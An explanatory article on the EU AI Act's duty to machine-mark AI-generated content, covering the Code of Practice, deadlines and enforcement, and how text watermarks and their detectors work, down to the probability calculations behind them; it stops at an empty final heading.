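# The EU duty to mark AI-generated content, and whether it goes too far

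## What does the EU require, of whom and since when?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 50(2) requires companies that offer generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, pictures, sound or video, to mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for those already on the market. It covers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as well as image, voice and video generators, and it applies whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Critics object that marks spoil text, that they fail too often to be worth the trouble, that the duty covers much harmless writing, and that it extends a European rule to the rest of the world.

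The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies directly in every member state. One of its four risk categories covers AI systems that pose "transparency risks", meaning that people may not realise they are dealing with a machine or with something a machine made. Article 50 sets out the duties for this category. The *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a non-binding interpretation by the European Commission, the EU's executive, list four of them. Chatbots must disclose that they are AI. Generative systems must mark their output. Organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform the people exposed to it. Those who use AI to make deepfakes, or to write certain published texts, must label them.

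### Providers and deployers

The marking duty falls on the provider, which is the person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. This applies wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the system. OpenAI, for example, is the provider of ChatGPT. A company can also become a provider without building a system from scratch. In one of the European Commission's examples, a firm becomes the provider of a new system when it modifies another provider's generative system with new training data and puts it into service under its own name.

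A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. An advertising agency that generates a clip with a tool it has bought is a deployer. The agency's designers are not separate deployers, and neither is a client who commissions the advertisement but leaves the choice of tools to the agency. A company that builds a generator in-house and makes deepfakes with it is both a provider and a deployer and has the duties of both.

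A private person who makes a deepfake for personal reasons and spreads it on social media is not a deployer unless the activity regularly earns them money, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms. Online platforms that only carry other people's content are not deployers either. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks, but the AI Act does not make them liable if they fail to. This explains much of why the Act relies so heavily on providers. The provider's mark is the only sign of origin that the Act guarantees on a private person's fake, and whether it survives until a viewer sees the fake depends partly on companies that have no duty under the Act to keep it.

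### Labels, metadata and watermarks

A generated photograph can carry a label, metadata or a watermark. A label is a notice that people can see, such as an icon in the corner or the words "AI-generated" underneath. Metadata is information stored in the file with the picture, like the date and camera model in an ordinary photograph. Viewers do not normally see it, but software can read it, and the provider can sign it digitally so that later tampering can be detected. A watermark consists of changes to the pixels that are too slight for the eye to notice. A detector, a program that tests content for one provider's mark, can find them.

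In the debate over Article 50(2), "watermark" nearly always means a hidden mark. The word also has an older sense, a logo printed visibly across an image, and *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) counts such logos among the visible methods.

Metadata is easy to lose because a screenshot creates a new file without it. A watermark is harder to separate from the content. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary EU code that companies may sign to show compliance, therefore uses watermarks to complement signed metadata.

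Text is hard to mark. A PDF or Word document can carry metadata, but words copied from a chat window cannot, so the mark has to be in the choice of words. A language model writes in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and at each step several tokens would usually fit. A text watermark guides these choices so that they form a statistical pattern over a long enough passage, and anyone with the secret key can test for it. A short passage contains too few choices for the pattern to show. The Code therefore exempts text of under 200 tokens, or around 150 words, from watermarking, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's digest of the rules.

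### What Article 50(2) demands

EU lawmakers gave their reasons for the duty in recital 133 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They explain the law's aims and help courts to interpret it, but create no duties of their own. The lawmakers were concerned about misinformation and manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and the deception of consumers. They also wanted ways to trace where information comes from. They therefore called for providers to build in technical means of showing that an output came from an AI system "and not a human".

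The recital also lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods for proving where content came from, logging and fingerprinting. Logging means that the provider keeps a record of its outputs and can check later content against it. Fingerprinting works similarly, but the provider keeps a short code computed from each output instead of the output itself. Providers may combine these techniques or use others, and the AI Act makes none of them compulsory.

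According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers are legally required to mark outputs "in a machine-readable format" and make sure that they are "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The duty extends to general-purpose AI systems, which can serve many different purposes, and covers audio, images, video and text. The Guidelines define these broadly. According to Orrick's digest, text is any content made up of characters or numbers that people can read and interpret, and video includes virtual reality. Content doesn't have to be realistic or important, so the duty in principle covers a chatbot's birthday poem as well as a forged speech by a minister. The main exemption is for standard editing and for changes that leave the user's material substantially as it was.

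"Machine-readable" and "detectable" are separate requirements. A company could hide a signal in every picture but keep the means of reading it to itself, so nobody outside the company could detect the mark. According to Orrick's summary of the Guidelines, a provider must therefore make a means of detection available, and people must be able to understand the result.

The marking duty in Article 50(2) requires a machine-readable format and does not mention anything that a person has to see. There has been some confusion about whether the mark must also be visible, since Article 50(5) requires that "the information referred to in paragraphs 1 to 4" reach the people concerned clearly, at the latest on first exposure. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) describes the marking duty as a dual one, with a label for humans as well as a mark for machines, although paragraph 2 mentions only the latter.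 The legal guide IP STARS, writing on the draft Guidelines, also found no express obligation to make the mark perceptible, and asked how often anyone checks content in a detection tool. A reader who never uses one learns nothing from the mark unless a platform, a browser or a newsroom runs a detector on the reader's behalf.

The next sentence of Article 50(2) sets the standard that marks and detectors must meet. They must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable". The definitions in the Guidelines, as Orrick gives them, come to roughly this:

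- Effective: the solution can detect its own marks and lets people identify AI content.
- Interoperable: different marks and detectors work together across companies and systems, so that a newsroom would not need a separate tool for every provider.
- Robust: the solution still tells AI content from other content under varying conditions, for instance after somebody has compressed a photograph or reworded part of an essay.
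- Reliable: it does so accurately across many sorts of content. Missed marks count against it, and so do false alarms on human work.

Article 50(2) sets no minimum detection rate, the share of marked passages that a detector recognises, and no maximum false positive rate, the share of unmarked passages that it wrongly reports as marked. *Transparency as Architecture* objected in March 2026 that the law defines none of the four criteria in operational terms and that the technical standards that might do so were still in preparation. Four months later, the Guidelines defined the criteria in words, without numerical thresholds. The criteria can also conflict. A detector set to raise fewer false alarms will miss more marks, and a mark that every company's software can read is easier for an adversary to study and remove. According to Orrick, the Code has signatories strive for the "best possible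 balance", which is sensible but leaves much to the discretion of whoever judges the result.

Providers' marks must have the four qualities only "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the limitations of each type of content, the costs, and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which technical standards may reflect. The feasibility limit protects a provider whose chatbot gives a one-line answer that no known method could watermark. The Commission accepts in the Guidelines that the cost of marking can be disproportionate to a marginal gain, and that a less robust metadata mark may be enough in a closed and controlled environment. The state of the art can also make the duty stricter, because a method that satisfies the law in 2026 may fall short once better ones are in general use.

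These allowances apply only to the sentence about quality, not to the one before it, which requires outputs to be marked and detectable. On a strict reading, a provider that cannot apply a strong mark must therefore still apply a weak one. In its Guidelines, the European Commission reads the paragraph more leniently and envisages a narrow exemption from marking for some business-to-business and industrial uses, on grounds of proportionality. The Guidelines are not binding, so only the Court of Justice of the European Union can decide authoritatively which reading is right.

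### The deployer's label

Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell viewers and readers that certain content is artificial. It covers far less content than the providers' duty to add a hidden mark. The AI Act defines a deepfake as a picture, sound recording or video that somebody has made or altered with AI, that resembles existing people, things, places or events, and that a person would wrongly take for authentic or truthful. The deployer must disclose that a deepfake is artificial in a way people can perceive without any special tool. The European Commission points out that deployers cannot simply rely on the provider's hidden mark for this. If a work is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, the disclosure may be discreet enough not to spoil it.

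The definition of a deepfake does not cover text, which has a separate, narrower rule in Article 50(4). A deployer must label AI text only if it publishes the text to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. Even then, the duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The review must address the substance of the text, so a spell-check is not enough.

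If a newspaper has a chatbot draft a report on a hospital closure, and an editor checks the facts, approves the text and takes responsibility for it, the newspaper may print the report without a label. The chatbot's provider should still have put a machine-readable mark in the draft, because the exception for editorial review applies only to the duty of the deployer, here the newspaper. The provider cannot know, when the chatbot generates the text, whether an editor will review it.

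### The delay to December 2026

Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026. On 24 July the EU published an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. This law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added Article 111(4) to the AI Act, which gave providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2). Providers of systems launched from 2 August onwards got no grace period, and neither did deployers. Nobody has to go back and label content from before August.

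Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported in May that negotiators for the EU institutions had provisionally agreed to cut the delay from six months, which would have lasted until February 2027, to three. The final law instead allows four months, from 2 August to 2 December, and recital 38 of the Omnibus gives the same figure. In that recital, the European Parliament and Council justify the transition by the need of providers to adapt their practices "without disrupting the market", but they do not explain why they settled on four months instead of six.

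Other parts of the AI Act got much more time. The Omnibus moved the starting date for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education from August 2026 to December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. Harmonised standards for watermarking were not ready either, as Tech Jacks Solutions observed in May, so providers of generative AI had some reason to feel unfairly treated.

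Article 111(4) also has no rule on when an updated chatbot counts as a new system. The equivalent paragraph for high-risk systems does have one, based on significant changes in design. The question mattered a good deal for generative AI in the autumn of 2026, but it matters much less now that the grace period is over for everyone.

### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. For large companies, the limit is the higher of the two, which is the percentage once turnover exceeds 500 million euros. For small and medium-sized firms, it is the lower, and the Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies just too large to count as medium-sized.

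National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules in each member state, will do most of the enforcement, and the European Commission describes the role of its own AI Office as limited. This is probably right by number of companies, but it understates the Office's role by number of users. Under Article 75(1), as amended by the European Parliament and Council, the AI Office alone supervises most systems made by the same company or corporate group as the general-purpose model they run on. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all fit that description. The Office is also responsible for AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise the many firms that build products on another company's model, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the systems that EU institutions use.

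The AI Office can demand information, inspect business premises and order a company to give it access to a system. Before it finds a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings. If the company offers commitments, the Office can make them binding and close the case without finding a breach. If a company ignores an order, the Office can impose daily penalty payments. A national authority that suspects one of the big providers can ask the Office to step in, and the Office must reply within four months.

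The Office must publish its decisions on breaches and on binding commitments, including the names of the parties and any penalty, so a ruling against a major chatbot provider would be public. If the provider's system was on the market before August 2026, the case could cover only marks missing since 2 December.

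## Must a provider use a watermark, or will another mark do?

The AI Act does not require a watermark. Article 50(2) requires a machine-readable mark but lets the provider choose the technique. A company that signs the Code, however, commits to watermarking nearly everything its systems generate, apart from very short text. A company that does not sign may use another mark, but it has to satisfy the authorities that the mark is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. A provider could conceivably do this for pictures, but would struggle to find an alternative to watermarking for text copied out of a chat window.

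### What a company gains by signing

A signatory may rely on the Code to show any authority that it complies with Article 50(2). The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reports that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code, and that authorities may treat adherence as a mitigating factor when they set a fine. But signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, so an authority can still investigate a signatory and find its marks too weak.

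The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) confirms that a company can decline to sign the Code without breaking any rule. But the company must be ready to explain and document how its own measures satisfy the law. It may have to carry out a "gap analysis" comparing those measures with the Code's, and it may receive more requests for information. The Code is therefore likely to be the benchmark even for companies that don't sign it.

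The European Commission says that different national authorities will assess such alternatives individually. A start-up that builds an image generator on another company's model might persuade the authority in one country but not in another. The providers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run less risk of conflicting decisions, because the AI Office alone supervises those systems. Without the Code, however, they would still have to produce the evidence.

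The Code has one section for providers and another for deployers. A company may sign either or both, but it must accept every commitment in a section it signs. A provider that is willing to digitally sign its metadata but objects to text watermarks cannot sign the section and exclude the watermarks. A signatory can withdraw later, but it then loses the benefits of signing.

The Code's wording adds to the pressure on providers to watermark. The Code, by Bontcheva and colleagues, uses "will" for measures that a signatory must meet to comply with Article 50(2) itself, and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. Watermarking is a "will" measure. The European Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations to the AI Act. If both statements are right, the Act already requires most providers to watermark, given the present state of the art, although its articles never use the word. A company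 that has not signed the Code can dispute this by pointing to the Code's own recitals, which allow even a single technique if the provider can prove that the technique has all four legal qualities. Both readings are open until the Court of Justice rules.

### The July assessments, the Guidelines and the signatories

Companies signed the Code on condition that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate. Without that approval, signing would have carried less legal weight. On 8 July 2026 the Commission issued an opinion that the Code adequately covers the marking and labelling duties, and the Board endorsed that assessment the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

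The assessments concern the text of the Code, not any particular company's marks. An opinion also leaves the Code voluntary. The AI Act as first adopted offered a stronger form of approval, an implementing act through which the Commission could give a code general validity throughout the EU.

The Guidelines followed on 20 July, less than two weeks before Article 50 began to apply. They deal with what the law covers, while the Code deals with how to comply. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) observes that the Guidelines are not binding but will carry weight in practice, because the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. The final version also refers to the Code as a means of showing compliance.

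About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, and roughly half of them were small and recent companies. Most joined as deployers, so the total is of little use for judging the Code's effect on watermarks. The European Commission (2026) later counted 192 signatures for the deployers' section, including those of the jeweller Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania, and 95 for the providers' section, with many names on both lists. Some of the 95 may have no duty of their own as providers, since sellers of marking tools can also sign that section. But the 95 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, so the Code's rules on marking cover most of the widely used chatbots.

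### Which content needs which mark

Under Measure 1.1, signatories must put at least two layers of marking on audio, images, video and "containerised text" (text inside a structured file such as a PDF or Word document). One layer is digitally signed metadata and the other is an imperceptible watermark. The requirement lasts as long as no single technique can meet all four legal qualities.

Sub-measure 1.1.1 requires the metadata to record whether AI generated or manipulated the content, with a digital signature and, where the system has a clock, a time stamp. The metadata need not name the company or the model, although Measure 1.3 encourages this. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, concludes that only C2PA, the open standard behind Content Credentials, meets the criteria for signed metadata, although the Code does not mention it. If IPTC is right, a signatory has about as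 little choice over metadata as over watermarks.

Text outside a file, which the Code calls "free-form", cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. It will not always be easy to distinguish from text inside a file, which the Code calls "containerised". The Code's glossary counts text inside an HTML file as containerised, but gives text shown on a website as an example of free-form text.

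For most outputs, the rules come to this:

| Content | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Audio, images, video | Required | Required |
| Text in a file, 200 tokens or more | Required | Required |
| Text in a file, under 200 tokens | Required | Not required |
| Free-form text, 200 tokens or more | Not possible | Required |
| Free-form text, under 200 tokens | Not possible | Not required |

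Bontcheva and colleagues define "very short text" as text so short that in many cases no method can watermark it with even basic reliability. Based on the technology available in June 2026, they set the limit at 200 tokens, and they expect it to fall as methods improve. A signatory must watermark text above the limit, even where the watermark is less reliable than it would be in a much longer passage.

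A chatbot's answer of 100 words may therefore carry no mark. Reed Smith reports that the final Guidelines also exempt short outputs from the marking duty, although Article 50(2) itself has no exception for short text. The exemption makes technical sense, but it covers many of the texts that people use for manipulation at scale, since a fake product review or a social media post rarely runs to 150 words.

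Measure 1.1 also accepts a single layer of marking for some AI systems built into physical products. The product must work in a closed environment, its output must be mainly instructive, and technical measures must stop anyone from capturing or exporting that output. A machine that generates spoken operating instructions might qualify if users could not save the audio, but an ordinary phone app would not.

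For a chatbot, the obvious alternative to a watermark is a log of its outputs, which would leave the text unchanged. Sub-measure 1.1.3 of the Code permits logging and fingerprinting only as supplements to other marks. It also requires signatories to give users control over what is logged and how long it is kept. A provider that hasn't signed the Code could still argue for a log, since recital 133 of the AI Act lists logging as a technique. But Article 50(2) requires outputs to be "marked", and a log adds no mark to the text.

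Under Measure 1.2, signatories must make best efforts to keep metadata already on a file when a user uploads it for editing, and they must forbid users to tamper with metadata. They may not sell or promote tools for removing marks. Providers of open-source systems need only alert users to good practice, because a ban would conflict with the freedom their licences grant.

### Who gets a detector

Measure 2.1 requires a signatory to offer a detector for every marking technique it uses. It can do this by publishing a specification from which others can build one, releasing software, or running an online service. The detector must be free, but a signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit very large numbers of requests if the detector is expensive to run. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society organisations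 always get unlimited free access.

If members of the public may encounter the content, they must have access to the detector. A company may restrict access to a closed professional group if its system serves only that group and it has effective safeguards against wider circulation.

Free-form text is the major exception. Under Sub-measure 2.1.2, a signatory may restrict its text watermark detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as authorities, journalists, researchers and educational organisations. Bontcheva and colleagues justify this on the grounds that text watermarks are less reliable and might give the public misleading results. The restriction must end once better methods become the state of the art. Until then, a university could get access to the detector and test an essay, but the student who wrote it might be unable to run the same test.

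A signatory must delete content submitted to its detector immediately after the test and may not use it for unrelated purposes. The result must show, where feasible, whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else, and the user can download it in a signed form. A signatory that replaces its detector must ensure the new one recognises old marks. A signatory that closes down must hand its detector over to the authorities.

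Without metadata, a person with a suspicious picture may have to try one company's detector after another. Measure 3.4 sets a deadline of 2 February 2027 for signatories to address this by at least one of the following means:

- a standard access method that lets software send a query to the right detector and interpret the answer;
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use;
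- a shared detector, run by a consortium that any signatory can join;
- another solution that works comparably well across signatories.

Reed Smith lists the date among the Article 50 deadlines, but it comes from the Code, not the AI Act. A provider that has not signed the Code must still make its marks interoperable as far as technically feasible.

### How the drafts changed

The AI Office organised the drafting, and six independent experts led it. They received 187 written submissions in a public consultation before the first draft. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) proposed demanding measures in December 2025. *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) made many of them voluntary in March 2026. The final text followed on 10 June.

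| Measure | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging or fingerprinting | Required where other marks fall short | Optional | Optional |
| Signed certificate of origin for free-form text | Required | Encouraged | Dropped |
| Marking built into AI models, for the benefit of companies that use them | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Record of each step in a file's history | Required where possible | Encouraged | Encouraged |
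| Forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI without a mark | Required of model providers | Optional | Optional |
| Function for adding a visible label | Required, on by default | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Extra watermark that anyone can read, for audio, images and video | Not included | Required | One of several options |
| Watermark on very short text | No exemption | Exempt, without a number | Exempt under 200 tokens |

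The first draft also included a separate duty to build marks into open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. That duty was dropped in March. The drafters had already warned that such marks offer limited security, because the information needed to find the watermark has to be released with the model.

Some less noticed requirements in the earlier drafts are missing from the final Code. The December draft required marking to preserve the quality of the generated content. The March draft required detectors to indicate, where feasible, how much confidence a result deserved, and losing that rule hurts anyone who has to act on a borderline result. The March draft also required signatories to host their detectors in the EU or let people run them locally. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the versions, still lists this rule, but the final text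 requires only that users in the EU can reach an online detector.

The experts gave a general explanation for the retreat in March, saying that they had turned elements of the first draft that went beyond the AI Act into voluntary measures. By then they had received comments from hundreds of participants in industry, academia and civil society, and contributions from member states and Members of the European Parliament, but they did not say who had asked for which change. Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers* (2026) reported the new draft as a relief for model providers. The providers certainly benefited, but this does not prove that the experts made the changes at their request. The exemption for short text has a clearer origin, because the experts had asked in December how to treat content that marking would make much worse or less useful.

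At least one participant, WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, wanted stronger rules instead. In its submission on the second draft, it called for them in four areas: privacy, the record of a file's history, open-weight models and public reporting. It argued that the measure on signed metadata, unlike those on watermarks and logs, did not address privacy. Under the final version of that measure, signatories are to keep privacy-sensitive information out of any richer metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. WITNESS had less success on the other points. Recording a file's history and marking at the model level remained voluntary, and signatories must show their compliance documents to the authorities on request but need not publish them.

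The final code sets a date for interoperability, which neither draft did, and in that respect the duty is harder than before, as Freshfields says. But signatories have more freedom over the method, because the publicly readable watermark that the March draft required is now one option among several.

The final Code also made it somewhat easier to replace the watermark. Under the March draft, a signatory using a different technique would have needed "independently verified benchmarks" to show that it was at least as good. Under Measure 1.1, the signatory can now rely on documented internal tests, subject to review by the authorities, until recognised benchmarks exist.

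### Can two marks do what one cannot?

Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no single technique has all four qualities that Article 50(2) demands. Critics can fairly ask why the EU legally requires something that no available tool can do. Bontcheva and colleagues agree that no single technique is enough for most content, especially content that people can share online. Under Commitment 3, they therefore judge a provider's marks together instead of one by one. Garina writes that the Code encourages providers to combine techniques, but the Code requires signatories to do so in most cases.

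The answer is largely convincing for pictures. Signed metadata provides most of the interoperability, because it follows an open standard that any company's software can read. It also rarely causes a false alarm, because a forger cannot easily imitate the provider's signature. A watermark provides most of the robustness, because it can survive a screenshot, which strips the metadata, but reading it normally requires the provider's own detector.

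Adding metadata to a watermark may make the marking only slightly more robust. Suppose, with invented figures, that metadata survives on 40% of the copies of a picture and the watermark on 90%. If the losses were unrelated, 94% of copies would carry at least one mark, only four percentage points more than with the watermark alone. Metadata helps even less against a determined forger, since anyone who knows how to attack the watermark can easily strip the metadata too.

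The argument does not work for free-form text, which has only one layer. The Code accepts a single layer there because metadata is impossible, not because a text watermark has all four qualities. The limits on detector access add to the problem. Measure 3.1 treats marks as effective when people can access and understand detection results, yet Sub-measure 2.1.2 allows signatories to deny most people access to the text detector. This restriction may well prevent false accusations, but it also means that the public gets little direct benefit from the watermark. The legal defence for text has to rest on the words "as far as this is technically feasible" in Article 50(2).

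There is also no common way yet to check whether a combination of marks is good enough. Commitment 3 of the Code requires signatories to show low error rates on varied samples, including content that their own system did not make. They must also test their marks against deliberate attacks and against ordinary handling, such as compression, cropping, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, or printing and scanning. But the Code sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks appear, signatories test against their own, so two companies could both report good results after tests of very different difficulty. The authorities may ask for the documents and for access to the marks and detectors, so they can repeat the tests themselves if they have the staff and expertise.

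## How do hidden marks in text and files work?

Watermarks rely on statistics, unlike signed metadata, which relies on cryptography. The text watermarks of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral all build on an idea from 2022. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among possible words. The watermark replaces those numbers with ones that look random but that anyone with a secret key can reproduce.

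### Signed metadata and image watermarks

Under C2PA, the provider's software computes a picture's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. It puts the hash in a note with a statement of origin and signs the note with a private key that only the provider holds. Any company's software can check the signature against the provider's public certificate and compare the hash with the picture. If both checks succeed, the provider issued this note for this picture. If somebody has edited the picture without adding a new signed note, the hash no longer matches.

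Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the credential on Claude's image files as a small signed note in the metadata. The note records that Claude made or processed the file and contains nothing about the user. Adding it doesn't change the picture, so a missing credential is not evidence that a human made the image.

For many current image watermarks, engineers train two neural networks together. One adds a faint pattern to the picture, and the other learns to find it after compression, cropping or a change of colours. Detection is statistical, so it can miss a mark or report one that isn't there, whereas a digital signature is either valid or not. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a 2022 talk, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, said he thought pixel-level marks were too easy to remove. He hoped instead to mark the output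 of OpenAI's image generator at a "conceptual" level, in the representation the generator turns into a picture, but he did not yet know whether that would work.

Providers use both marks because different changes destroy them. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports, for instance, that in May 2026 OpenAI began applying Google's SynthID watermark alongside C2PA metadata to images from ChatGPT. The same reasoning applies to documents. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号* (樊, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on an interview with one of OpenAI's watermark designers, points out that metadata can stay on a file whose text has been reworded, but easily disappears when the file changes format. A text watermark survives the change of format but not the rewording. C2PA metadata has less of an advantage here than other metadata, because the hash in the signed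 note would no longer match the reworded text.

### Choosing words with a secret key

A language model computes a probability for every token (usually a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, which has about 100,000 tokens in the GPT models that Aaronson described. Ordinary software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A text watermark changes only this draw, not the neural network.

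The new draw uses a pseudorandom function, a formula that turns a key and another input into a number. The same key and input always give the same number, but the numbers look random to anyone without the key. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* illustrates this with coin flips. A sequence of heads and tails generated from a secret number looks like fair tosses, but anyone who has the secret number can regenerate the sequence and compare. Twelve real tosses would match it by chance once in 4,096 tries.

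Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, admits that he never published a paper on his scheme. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, sets out the scheme's mathematics. The pseudorandom function takes the key, the last few tokens of the text and a candidate for the next token, and gives that candidate a number r between 0 and 1. The software then picks the candidate with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the candidate's probability.

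Suppose a sentence begins "The sky was", and the model considers three continuations:

| Candidate | Probability p | Keyed number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| overcast | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| windy | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

"Overcast" wins, although "grey" is twice as likely. "Windy" has a higher r than "grey" but comes last, because its exponent 1/p is 10, and raising r to that power makes it much smaller. "Windy" would have needed an r of about 0.93 to win. Different preceding words or a different key would change all three values of r, and across many such changes "grey" would win more often than either of the others.

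### Why each token keeps its probability

Averaged over all keys, the rule picks each token exactly as often as an ordinary random draw would.

Suppose token A has probability p and number r, and a rival token B has probability q and number s. A beats B if r^(1/p) is larger than s^(1/q), that is, if s is smaller than r^(q/p). Since s is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of this is r^(q/p).

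A has to beat every rival. The rivals' numbers are independent of each other, so the chances multiply and the exponents add up. The rivals' probabilities sum to 1 − p, so for a given r the chance that A wins is r^((1 − p)/p), which is the same as r^(1/p − 1). The last step is to average over all possible values of r:

∫₀¹ r^(1/p − 1) dr = 1 / (1/p) = p

A token with a probability of 30% therefore wins for 30% of keys. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Meta, gives a shorter proof that treats the rule as a race. Each token runs a lane of length −ln r at speed p, and the first to finish wins. The finishing times follow exponential distributions, so each token's chance of winning is proportional to its speed.

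A watermark with this property is distortion-free. Some earlier text watermarks distorted the output by dividing the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step and raising the probability of the green ones. Marked text then contained more green tokens than chance would produce, which is easy to detect, but the model chose some words more often than it otherwise would have. Aaronson's rule leaves each word's probability unchanged on average. It therefore does not correct the model's mistakes either, and a wrong word with a 2% chance of being chosen still has a 2% chance.

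### How the detector finds the pattern

The detector needs only the key and the text, not the prompt, the model or the probabilities. For every token, it recomputes r from the key and the preceding tokens, then adds up −ln(1 − r) over the whole passage to get a score. A token adds close to 0 when r is small, 2.3 when r is 0.9, and 4.6 when r is 0.99. Marking favors tokens with a high r, so marked text tends to score high.

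The writer of unmarked text chose the words without the key, so r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that a token's score exceeds some value x is the chance that r exceeds 1 − e^(−x), which is e^(−x). The score therefore follows the standard exponential distribution, whose average and variance are both 1. A passage of 200 unmarked tokens will score around 200, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14.

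Suppose the model has to choose between two equally likely tokens. Both have the same exponent, so the model picks the one with the larger r, and that token's score is the larger of two independent exponential scores. Imagine two alarm clocks that ring at random times with this distribution. The first ring comes after 0.5 on average, with a variance of 0.25. However long the other clock has already run, its remaining time averages 1, with a variance of 1. The later ring, which corresponds to the larger score, therefore comes after 1.5 on average, with a variance of 1.25. A marked choice between two equally likely tokens thus adds half a point to the expected score.

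If the next token is certain, p is 1 and the token is chosen whatever its r is. Its score averages 1 with a variance of 1, as in unmarked text, so it adds no signal.

Four equally likely tokens average about 2.08. Two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% average about 1.26, so even a lopsided choice leaves some trace. Most of that trace comes from the times when the unlikely token is chosen, which happens only if its r is very high.

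How easily a mark can be detected depends on the text's entropy, the usual measure of how open a choice is. Entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all candidates, which gives 0 for a certain token, about 0.33 for the 90-to-10 choice and 0.69 for the even one. Sander and colleagues state that a marked text's expected score exceeds the unmarked average by at least 0.645 times the text's total entropy. A provider that knows how predictable the text is can therefore estimate in advance how much of it a detector will need.

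### An example with 200 and 400 tokens

Suppose 40% of the tokens in a passage are choices between two equally likely candidates and the other 60% are forced. The average score per marked token is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2, and the variance is 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.1.

Unmarked text of 200 tokens scores 200 on average. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the detector should report a watermark only when the score exceeds about 233, which is 2.33 standard deviations above that average. Marked text of the same length scores 240 on average, with a standard deviation of √220, or about 14.8. Under a normal approximation, the detector catches about 68% of marked passages.

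With 400 tokens, the threshold is about 447 and marked text averages 480. The detection rate rises to 94% because the gap between marked and unmarked text doubles from 40 to 80 points, while the random variation grows only by a factor of √2.

| Length | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 38% | 15% |
| 200 tokens | 68% | 40% |
| 400 tokens | 94% | 81% |

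The normal approximation slightly overstates the detection rate for short passages. The exact distribution of the unmarked score is a gamma distribution, which raises the threshold for 200 tokens to about 234 and lowers the detection rate from 68% to about 64%. At 400 tokens the difference is negligible. Rijo reports that OpenAI measured rates of about 80% and 95% on psychology texts, using a different watermark and the same 1% target.

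The forced tokens in this example make the mark somewhat harder to detect because they add random variation without any signal. If the detector could ignore them and score only the 80 real choices in a 200-token passage, it would recognise about 97% of marked passages instead of 68%. Sander and colleagues apply this idea in TextSeal, Meta's watermark. Their detector runs a small language model over the text to estimate the entropy at each position, and it gives more weight to positions with higher entropy. This takes more computation, and the estimates are imperfect because the small model is not the one that wrote the text.

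### Facts, code and short replies

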